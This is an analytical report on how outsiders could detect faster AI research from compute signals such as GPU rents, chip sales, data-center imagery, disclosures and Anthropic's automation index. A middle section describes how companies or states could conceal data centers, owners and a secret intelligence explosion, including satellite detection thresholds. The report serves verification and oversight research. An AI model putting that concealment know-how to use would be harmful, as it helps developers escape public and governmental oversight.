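GPU rental prices respond faster than company accounts. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month. It found that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. It also publishes a composite index every hour, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

Advertised prices can still lag behind demand. Companies that rent out chips on demand tend to hold the price constant while customers rent more of their chips, then raise it in one step. SemiAnalysis therefore considers the share of chips in use a better early signal than price in this part of the market. SemiAnalysis also helps developers find chips to rent, which gives it unusually good access but means it isn't a fully neutral observer.

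The choice of index can change the measured rental price considerably. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of actual transactions with a median advertised price of $3.53, 29% higher. Indices can also disagree about the direction. Ornn Data figures in the Russian news report *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) show H100 rents falling as much as 23% below their January level in the first quarter, while SemiAnalysis found one-year contract prices rising steeply over the same months. The two may cover different kinds of rental, but an observer using only one would have misjudged part of the market.

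Even reports on the same data differ. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* says rents have risen since January by 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100, while the Russian report gives 143% and 54%. Asianet Newsable adds that rents were 9% to 143% above what steady depreciation over six years would imply. The Russian report's increases also range from 9% to 143%, so it may mistakenly present the comparison with depreciation as the change in price. Both reports support a large rise over the year, but neither report's figures are precise enough to use in a calculation.

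Research is only one of several possible causes. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the rise in early 2026 to customers who generated images and video or ran groups of agents. Supply also fell short of plans, because some cloud companies delayed or abandoned installations after server prices rose. Contract prices for ordinary server memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised their own prices by more than their costs had risen. AI developers also contributed by renewing their contracts for older chips instead of releasing them to the market, and may have wanted those chips for research, for customers or for both.

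GPU rents sometimes rise after the release of a successful model. The investor Tunguz (2026) reports that the hourly premium for renting a B200 over an H200 shrank to $0.28 in November 2025, then widened to $1.80 in the months after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February. The timing alone doesn't prove that the release caused the increase. If it did, rents probably rose because of customer demand, which came after the research behind the model was finished.

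More efficient models don't necessarily lower chip rents either. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that the price of tokens had fallen nearly 60% since May. Over the same period, usage grew, and customers who renewed multiyear rentals of Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice their original rate.

A developer that moved its own chips to research might not affect rents. Rents would respond only if the developer rented replacements or the customers it turned away found another supplier.

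### Usage limits, withdrawn products and supplier guidance

Tighter usage limits are the fastest public sign that a developer is short of chips, because customers notice them the day they take effect. In spring 2026, Anthropic's paying customers ran into limits and outages because its capacity hadn't kept up with demand. When Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. Competitors' limits can therefore move in opposite directions, and an observer needs to know how fast each company's customer base is growing before interpreting its limits.

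The hours when a usage limit applies could help show whether customer demand or research caused it. Axios reports that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, so a limit that applies only during those hours points to customer demand. A limit that continued through the night, while the number of customers stayed flat, would be better evidence that chips had been moved to research, though a failed data center or a late delivery could have the same effect.

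Withdrawn products are harder to interpret. A developer may drop a compute-heavy product to free chips for research, or because the product loses money, has few users or causes safety problems. A withdrawal is more informative if the product was popular and profitable and the developer offered no replacement.

Suppliers' forecasts cover future months. In November 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for its next quarter, 12% more than in the quarter before. But the next quarter had 14 weeks instead of 13, so weekly revenue would grow by only about 4%. The forecast also assumed no data center compute revenue from China, where Nvidia had just shipped $2.4 billion of these products in one quarter.

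Kress said demand still exceeded supply. As long as it does, Nvidia's forecast depends mostly on how many chips it can get made, and a new memory contract could raise the forecast even if no customer wanted more chips. Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from about 70% to 75%, partly because it expects more manufacturing capacity. It plans to charge higher prices that year, so some of the growth may not come from additional compute.

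### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

An observer who can detect faster research should also be able to detect a stop, and OpenAI's pauses offer a test of this. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this pause lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. It left the length of this pause open, saying it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

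Most indicators could hardly have responded to the two-week pause in August. OpenAI rents nearly all its compute and would normally owe the rent whether or not it trained a model. It could also have given the chips to customers or to research outside the pause. If the pause had stopped a fifth of OpenAI's computing and the chips had stood idle for the full two weeks, average use over a 13-week quarter would have fallen by about 3%, too little to show in a supplier's accounts even if the supplier charged by use.

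Power use would have responded at once. A fifth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was nearly 0.4 GW, and a utility could notice a drop of that size at a single site. The drop would be much harder to detect if it were spread over many sites or offset by work for customers. An outsider would need meter readings from before and during the pauses for the sites OpenAI uses.

The available price and sales data don't show whether OpenAI's pauses affected demand for chips. In the Ornn data, H200 rental prices rose sharply in late May, then fell by about a quarter, and were rising again in October. The Russian report doesn't date the fall, so an observer can't match it to a pause, and many other renters affect the price. Nvidia's data center revenue rose 21% in the quarter that included August and September. Its customers had probably ordered most of those chips before OpenAI's pauses began,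 so the rise isn't evidence that the pauses left demand unchanged. Neither source separates OpenAI's use of chips from everyone else's.

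## How companies could hide or disguise a build-up

The errors described so far come from delays, missing data and wrong assumptions. A company could also deliberately mislead outsiders about where its chips are, who owns them or what they are doing. A large site is very hard to hide. Companies often hide the owner's name, but it tends to come out before the site opens. They have little need to hide what the chips are doing, because outsiders can rarely see it.

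### Hiding a site

Epoch AI argues that cooling equipment reveals large data centers, because billions of dollars' worth of chips would overheat without massive chillers. A 1 GW site also draws as much electricity as about a million American homes. At Prometheus, its data center in Ohio, Meta uses weatherproof tents and rented space as well as its standard buildings. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI still estimated the site's power at 691 MW, using land use maps, gas turbine permits and images of the cooling equipment. However, Meta wasn't trying to hide the site.

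Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how governments could enforce an international limit on AI development. It estimates what would distinguish an unconcealed data center from other buildings.

| Computing capacity | Power | What an observer could recognise |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a building of only about 2,000 square meters |
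| 1,000 H100-equivalents | about 1 MW | Chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100-equivalents | about 0.1 MW | Almost nothing; the equipment fits in a 12-meter container |

A cooling tower stands out beside a small building because only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW. Their evidence comes from a single program, written by Joshua Clymer, that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data center in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. The largest of those four drew 3.2 MW, so the true limit could be well under 10 MW.

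As chips improve, more compute will fit under the same detection limit. With the chips Epoch AI expects in the fifth building at Google's Omaha site in 2028, 10 MW would power about 50,000 H100-equivalents. But a leading developer would gain little from sites small enough to go undetected today. Hiding a tenth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, or about 174,000 H100-equivalents, would take about 17 sites of 10,000 each, all with their own power connections, deliveries and staff.

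Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out an actively concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They also use sales records to estimate a rough maximum for the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (apparently counted in H100-equivalents) to their owners. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which leaves about a million unaccounted for. This maximum applies only to chips without a known owner. Outsiders know roughly how many chips Google owns, for example, but not where all of them are.

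A hidden site also needs a hidden power supply. Scher and Thiergart (2025) calculate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, a load that investigators might find by studying the grid and off-grid power plants. They note that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state might be able to generate that much covertly. They also expect spies, leaks and whistleblowers to help with detection.

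*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a data center could be hidden underwater. Such a site could in principle support a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents and might stay completely hidden while it operated. Maintenance is the biggest obstacle, because large training runs need a lot of hands-on repair. The site is much more likely to be detected during construction or maintenance, provided satellites monitor the ships that lay cables and the yards that build the equipment.

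The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has estimated how much compute a state could hide under Plan A, its proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in giant data centers, and the governments would find the others through suppliers' customer records. Rodriguez and Cox similarly say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that countries could declare.

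A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate that a Chinese effort started a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That would be 20,000 to 280,000 of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The group gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough to succeed. The chance of just staying undetected could be much higher.

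These estimates assume that two governments cooperate and can audit chip companies, and that the United States carries out the plan competently. An outside observer of Google or OpenAI has no such access. But a company would find it harder than a state to keep a build-up secret, because it can't order utilities, suppliers and local officials to keep quiet.

How much time observers have to find a site before it starts running depends mostly on how long construction takes. At Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia, workers began clearing land in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025, so observers had 20 months to spot it in satellite images. They had only about four months at xAI's first Colossus site, because the company converted an existing factory. In either case, observers would have needed a reason to look there.

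### Hiding the owner

Companies have often used project code names, shell companies and confidentiality agreements with local officials while they negotiate for land and tax breaks. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the city of Midlothian, Texas, had approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for a data center developer called Sharka LLC, which had registered in the state four months earlier. Officials declined to say who was behind it. Two months after the approval, the city revealed that Sharka was Google.

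In Arizona, Pima County officials signed confidentiality agreements about a data center known publicly as Project Blue. In July 2025, before the data center was running, the local news site Arizona Luminaria used a 2023 county memo to identify Amazon's cloud business as the intended user. A project that needs permits, public votes or tax breaks leaves documents outside the company, and journalists can request them.

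A data center's tenants can stay secret longer, because a rental contract needs no public vote. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it, because AI developers make private deals with cloud companies. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents and 221 MW of IT power. The Chinese company VNET runs it, but Epoch AI says only that the chips are "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

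When a financing company owns the chips, outsiders have a harder time linking them to the tenant, but the company's disclosures to lenders can reveal the tenant, as they did for Anthropic's Fluidstack sites.

### Hiding what the chips do

The essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers whether a company could accelerate its research enormously without the public noticing. It predicts that AI systems will take over much of AI research, after which capabilities could grow extremely fast. A company in that position might gain more from using its best model for research than from selling it. The company might also fear that publicity would make competitors race harder, attract foreign spies or lead its own government to intervene.

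A company's data centers would probably not reveal an acceleration in its AI progress. If the acceleration took only a few months, the company would have built or rented most of its capacity beforehand. Data centers that serve weaker models to customers also look much like those that run research agents, so outsiders would not see the company move chips from one use to the other.

Investors could make it difficult to hide a build-up. By one estimate, an intelligence explosion would cost between $70 million and $2 trillion, with $10–100 billion as the main case. Most investors want to see growing sales before they provide that much. But private investors have paid for projects of this size before, such as the $54 billion Gorgon gas project in Australia, and the company could still bring in revenue by selling weaker models.

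By 2026 the largest developers might not have needed to raise new money for a secret project. Even a full year of compute spending at Anthropic's third-quarter rate falls well within the author's main range. But a developer would still need income from customers or new money from investors to pay for the capacity it had already reserved. If it took many chips away from customers, its revenue would suffer, and investors would notice within a quarter or two.

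Employees could reveal the acceleration at any time, though the author argues that fewer people would know about it because a small group of researchers could direct thousands of AI agents. A warning might fail to convince anyone, because the public has heard many exaggerated claims about AI. A commenter suggested that a whistleblower would need evidence, such as internal correspondence or records of the model doing research by itself. The author became somewhat more optimistic about whistleblowers after the discussion.

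Past leaks support that optimism. Estimates of how OpenAI and Anthropic use compute have relied heavily on investor documents and an internal memo that the companies did not publish. But such leaks are irregular, and their information is often months out of date.

Suppliers can see more of a build-up than the public can. A cloud company, for example, knows which developer rents its chips and how much power they draw. It could notice that the developer's load no longer rises and falls with office hours, which might mean that the developer's own agents had replaced paying users. But paying users who run agents overnight could cause the same change, and the cloud company has little reason to publish what it sees.

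Securities law limits what companies can say more than what they can leave out. In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main rule against misleading investors. A company can break the rule if leaving out a fact makes one of its statements misleading. The standard for a prospectus is stricter because the company is also liable if it omits an important fact that regulations require it to disclose. Even so, Anthropic's prospectus reported total compute spending without dividing it between research and serving customers. A company that had published figures on the automation of its research would find it harder to stay silent if those figures became badly out of date.

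The most measurable objection in the essay is that someone might notice a company has far more compute than its public models need. The essay concedes in a footnote that this would be very hard to establish, because outsiders would need to know how much compute each model requires and how much customers use it. A company ahead in research could also serve small, efficient models and keep most of its chips for itself.

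Anthropic's accounts show how misleading such a comparison can be. An observer who assumed that the serving cost per dollar of revenue had stayed the same since the first half of 2025 would have expected a serving cost of $14.3 billion a year later, six times the actual figure and more than the company's entire compute bill. A large gap between compute and sales is also normal for a developer that, like Anthropic, openly uses most of its compute for research and internal purposes.

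A second commenter doubted that research would suddenly speed up, and expected competition to keep cheap models nearly as useful as the best ones. The author answered that progress could be smooth inside the company and still look uneven from outside. If research sped up while the company kept its usual release schedule, each new model would improve on the previous one by more than before. Observers might then learn more from the size of these improvements than from data centers, unless the company stopped releasing its best models.

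The author thinks a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely but plausible. The argument that a company could keep it secret is strong if the acceleration lasts a few months, since there would be no time for new construction or investors to expose it. The argument is much weaker if the acceleration lasts years, because the company would need more chips and money to buy them, and more people would have a chance to talk.

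### DeepSeek's hardware

Chinese developers have another reason to be discreet about hardware, because US law bars the sale of Nvidia's most capable AI chips to China. The best-known dispute concerns DeepSeek. In its December 2024 technical report on V3, the company said that training the model had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. The following month, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H800.

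Both figures could be right, because they measure different things. DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers one training run, which would have taken about 57 days on 2,048 chips. The company said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. A fleet of 50,000 chips provides 438 million chip-hours a year, so the run would have used less than 1% of them. The $5.6 million is therefore not comparable with an American developer's annual research budget, which covers much more than one training run.

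The size of a training run can't confirm how many chips a company has. If DeepSeek's ratio of total research compute to final training compute was between MiniMax's and OpenAI's, research for a model like V3 would have cost $25–58 million. Running 50,000 chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $876 million. The difference could mean that DeepSeek had far fewer than 50,000 chips, that it trained other models, or that it used most of its chips for something else.

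Even with later evidence, outsiders cannot easily tell what hardware DeepSeek uses. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, notes that journalists have widely reported that DeepSeek trains on Huawei's Ascend chips, but the company has not said so in its model documentation. This is not unusual, as Hugging Face found no sign of the hardware behind at least 40% of the top models it examined.

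Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* analyses a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the company's computing infrastructure and Huawei's systems to investors in detail. An executive's remarks to investors are useful evidence of what the company wants investors to believe, but analysts still have to check the claims against supply records and technical limits.

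### Huawei's Horinger site and China's total

Huawei announced its Horinger data center, so observers knew where to look and who owned it, but they still had to infer what was inside. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news report on Epoch AI's November 2026 study, says analysts estimated 286 MW of cooling capacity across four buildings, three of them in operation. They checked this estimate against the capacity of the site's electrical substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW).

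Epoch AI assumed that the buildings were only partly full and multiplied their capacity by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the wider Horinger district. Applied to 286 MW, this gives 217 MW, almost exactly the 216 MW of IT power that Epoch AI expects once the fourth building opens. The three running buildings have an estimated 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, mostly from about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips. If all their racks were full, the same method would give about 107,000 H100-equivalents, and satellite images could not show which number is closer to the truth.

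Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Horinger's power capacity is 170 MW, about 18% of the 946 MW estimated for Colossus 2 in June. Because Horinger's Huawei chips do much less calculation per watt, an observer who compared only power would have overestimated its relative computing capacity by a factor of about 2.5. It is uncertain how full Horinger's racks are, but even full racks would give it only about 9% of Colossus 2's compute.

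Estimates for China as a whole are much less certain. For ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one author counted the chips that China had bought, smuggled, made or could use remotely, while another worked backwards from the compute its AI models needed. Working independently, both arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk said it would be "shocked" if the figure were accurate to much better than a factor of ten. Smuggling and remote access are the largest unknowns.

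The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents for October 2026, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. About a million of these are in foreign clouds that Chinese companies use remotely. The two national totals may refer to different months, but the difference of 1.8 million equals about 22 sites the size of Horinger. Better images of Chinese data centers would resolve only part of this difference, because the rented foreign chips are outside China.

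### Announcing more than gets built

Observers can also overestimate a build-up because companies announce capacity early. Announcing a large project early can help a developer attract tenants and lenders. Optimism also inflates grid requests. Reports of plans can mislead even if the company has said nothing.

The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites people familiar with the project, and describes a DeepSeek site of roughly 1 GW that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips there, for inference rather than training, and that the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. Epoch AI's assumptions for a Horinger building with the same chips imply about 1.8 kW of IT power and half an H100-equivalent per chip. At those rates, 160,000 chips would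 use about 280 MW and provide nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents. An observer who included the full gigawatt in a 2028 forecast would mostly be counting capacity for which nobody has reported a chip order.

The Federation of American Scientists found that construction of Khazna's data center in Ajman was well behind what the company had announced. A forecast based on the original opening date would have made the same error, counting the site's full capacity for all of 2026, when little or none of it was due to be running.

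## Combining the indicators: a test on 2026

Delays, misattribution and disguise mean that most outside signals have several possible explanations, so an observer has to decide how much weight to give each signal. A signal's likelihood ratio is its probability if research is accelerating, divided by its probability if research is not accelerating. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the prior odds of acceleration by this ratio. A signal with a ratio close to 1 barely changes the odds, however much money is involved.

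### A weak signal and a strong one

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that research is accelerating, which is odds of 0.25. All probabilities in this example are invented. Companies have a 90% chance of raising their capex plans if research is accelerating and an 80% chance if it isn't. The ratio is 1.125, so higher capex plans increase the odds to 0.28 and the probability to about 22%. The share of compute used for research has a 50% chance of rising if research is accelerating and a 15% chance if it isn't. That ratio is 3.3, so a rise in this share alone increases the odds from 0.25 to 0.83 and the probability to about 45%.

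| Signal (invented figures) | If accelerating | If not | Ratio | 20% becomes, if seen | 20% becomes, if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher capex plans | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 22% | 11% |
| Rising research share of compute | 0.5 | 0.15 | 3.3 | 45% | 13% |

With these numbers, the observer would learn more from flat capex plans than from rising ones. But software-led acceleration may not require any purchases. An observer who expects acceleration to come from software should therefore lower the 0.9 towards 0.8, and would then learn little from flat plans either.

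### Signals with a common cause

Multiplying the ratios of indicators that share a cause overstates the evidence. Suppose an observer sees record chip orders, record supplier revenue, new construction and more grid requests, and gives each a ratio of 1.5 (also invented). The product is 5.1, which would raise the 20% to 56%. But a single decision to build data centers would produce all four. Once the observer knows about the chip orders, the other three are likely whether or not research is accelerating, so their ratios fall to nearly 1. The correct estimate is then close to 27%, which is what one indicator alone would give.

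The general rule is to use the ratio for each new signal given the ones already seen:

Combined ratio = ratio of A × ratio of B given A

Dependence between indicators can also make their combination stronger evidence. If customer demand drives a build-up, capex rises while the research share tends to fall. In the example, once the observer knows that capex has risen, the chance of a rising research share without acceleration might therefore be only 0.10. The ratio for the research share becomes 5, and the two signals together raise the probability of acceleration from 20% to 58%. Multiplying the original ratios would have given 48%.

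### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The company published the figure alongside three measurements meant to show the pace of AI development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic built the index by applying a scale from Epoch AI to Slack messages and other internal records. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic rated more than 90% of the work at a level where AI at least collaborates, and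 none of it at AL5.

The jump from under 1% to 26% could come from a slightly better model if much of the work was just below the line between AL3 and AL4 in February. The index also tracks how work gets done but doesn't measure how much that work contributes to the next model. Researchers may hand over tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which raises the share that Claude leads without saving anyone time.

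Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A newer model might rate the same Slack thread differently, so Anthropic would need to rate old and new records with the same model to show a trend.

Anthropic also disclosed that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Without a comparable figure for an earlier month, outsiders can't calculate how fast that number is growing.

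### How much faster Anthropic's research became

Anthropic's public estimates of its speed were more cautious than its index. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the report, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that a factor above two was plausible. The evaluation organisation METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public wording was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

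According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in its September system card for Opus 5.5, the document released with the model. The later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times, and neither figure establishes a doubling.

METR then made its own estimate with unusually good access. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between mid-August and late October, doing the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but supplied free tokens for the work. METR published its conclusions on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

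METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress was around twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

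The statistical interval understates the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis. An estimate of 1.1 would leave almost nothing to explain. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored lower than they should have, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

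Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warning that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

METR guessed, again with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. At 1.9 times the old pace, the extra progress is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, less than a doubling. But Anthropic's researchers already used some AI in the baseline years, so a comparison with no AI would give a higher number. METR also considered its interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace.

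The surveys gave much larger figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers about their own productivity.

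Even an accurate figure of 12 would be compatible with a doubling. If AI made half of the work behind a new model 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would take 54% of the original time (0.5 + 0.5/12), so progress would be about 1.8 times as fast.

METR's findings also suggest that the automation index is a poor guide to when the acceleration began. METR dates the faster pace from October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of the work in February 2026. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and an index of AI-led work gives little weight to such assistance. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

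### What outsiders could see in the same months

The outside signals from February to August 2026 were mostly strong, and nearly all of them had another good explanation.

| Signal | What outsiders saw | Another explanation | Evidence on timing or size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide chip sales | Computing power sold grew about 2.5-fold a year | The existing trend | None |
| Capex plans | Hyperscalers raised their plans for 2026 | Customer demand, higher prices | None |
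| Chip rents | One-year H100 rents rose 38% from October 2025 to March 2026 | Customers, late installations | Timing fits, perhaps by coincidence |
| Anthropic's new contracts | It rented Colossus 1 in May | Customers wanted more than it could serve | None |
| Released models | A jump in capability with Anthropic's Mythos | A single jump, with no lasting change of pace | Suggests spring 2026; size unclear |

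Rents began to rise in the month to which METR dates the change in Anthropic's pace, which makes them the most tempting of these indicators to rely on. But customer demand could explain much of the rise, so an observer who inferred the acceleration from rents would have got the date right with little reason to be confident in it.

Knowing Anthropic's exact compute bill would not have helped much either. The bill rose 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, close to the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for the company over the longer term. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. If that is right, compute, the main quantity that chip counts and satellite images help to estimate, stayed roughly on trend while the pace of research changed.

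The research share of Anthropic's compute rose from at least 51% to at least 66%, though outsiders learned this only from the October prospectus. With the invented probabilities above, the rise would have moved an observer's probability of acceleration from 20% to 45%. But cheaper serving could explain the whole rise. An observer who knew this might raise the probability of seeing such a rise without acceleration from 0.15 to 0.35, and would then reach only 26%.

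Published capability scores gave somewhat better evidence than hardware, but they were incomplete. Thezvi argues that someone who looked only at released models could see a step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. A step and a steeper trend are hard to tell apart over a few months, because a single jump also makes a fitted line steeper. Anthropic had scores that outsiders did not, from three newer models whose training runs finished between July and October, and these made the case for a steeper trend much stronger.

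Epoch AI's capabilities index did not clearly show a change in 2026. Its best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with 14 a year since September 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures, including the index, had sped up since 2023 rather than following a single straight trend. Two straight lines fitted best, and the change seemed to come from reasoning models, which suggests an earlier acceleration than the one METR studied.

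The best score can also miss a change at one company, because it depends on whichever developer is ahead, and GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's model. The two indexes also measure different things. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version includes more coding and agentic tasks, while progress in mathematics drives more of the upper end of Epoch AI's. He would watch Anthropic's because coding agents matter more for a feedback loop in research. His favorite single benchmark is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, but METR said in May that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

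Well-informed people also failed to predict the change. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Outside indicators would therefore have left an observer close to the starting estimate. They could not have shown that Anthropic's research had sped up, let alone by a factor of 1.9. METR's figure is uncertain, though, which makes the test hard to score. If the true speedup was nearer 1.1 or 1.3, the indicators missed much less.

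### Data that would discriminate better

Dated scores for a developer's unreleased models, together with the compute used to train them, would probably help most. They would be direct evidence of whether capabilities are improving faster than before and whether more hardware explains it. Toner and colleagues list the gap between internal and released models among the easiest indicators to collect now. They rate measurements of research progress as easy to collect and especially valuable.

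One such measurement is the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Chan and colleagues propose reporting it as a yearly percentage reduction, separately for training and inference. If the compute needed normally falls to a third of its previous level each year, and research doubles its pace, it would fall to a ninth in one year. An outsider could distinguish a third from a ninth even with fairly large measurement errors. The comparison works less well for abilities that small or old models don't have at all.

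Chan and colleagues' metric for the distribution of compute would show how much a company uses for each research activity, including internal inference. They say developers still need systems to classify how they use compute, but Anthropic seems to have at least a rough one. It reported that in one week of July 2026, safety work took about 6% of the compute used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research.

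Those two percentages limit how much of the total AI-driven research could have used. If it used a fraction x, its safety work used 0.12x, which cannot exceed the 6% for all safety work. So x was at most about half, or 57% allowing for rounding. This holds only if Anthropic classified both figures in the same way, and it calls them conservative estimates. The same calculation for February would have given at least a limit on how much the research had changed.

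A growth figure needs a starting level to be useful. OpenAI said the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. That means the share started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but it could have ended anywhere from a small fraction of a percent to nearly 100%.

The capital share is compute spending as a percentage of all spending on AI research and development. Chan and colleagues consider it relatively easy for companies to track, and a rise could mean that AI is replacing researchers. In a hypothetical example, a developer spends $4 billion on compute and $1 billion on staff, a capital share of 80%. It replaces a fifth of its staff spending with agents that cost half as much, and the share rises to 84%. If it had instead kept all its staff and doubled its compute spending for a larger training run, the share would have risen to 89%.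 Ordinary growth in training can easily hide a substantial shift of work from staff to AI.

For this reason, Chan and colleagues recommend using their metrics together. The capital share would be more informative alongside staff numbers and the distribution of compute. Toner and colleagues suggest another useful split, between compute for experiments designed by people and by AI. This would show how far managers trust their agents' judgment about what to try, which is closer to the question than the number of agents running.

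### Disclosure rules

The main transparency rules for advanced AI do not require these figures. Toner and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 reveal little about how far companies have automated their research. They add that the EU's AI Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU, where much of this research happens. Anthropic voluntarily published its index and invited METR in.

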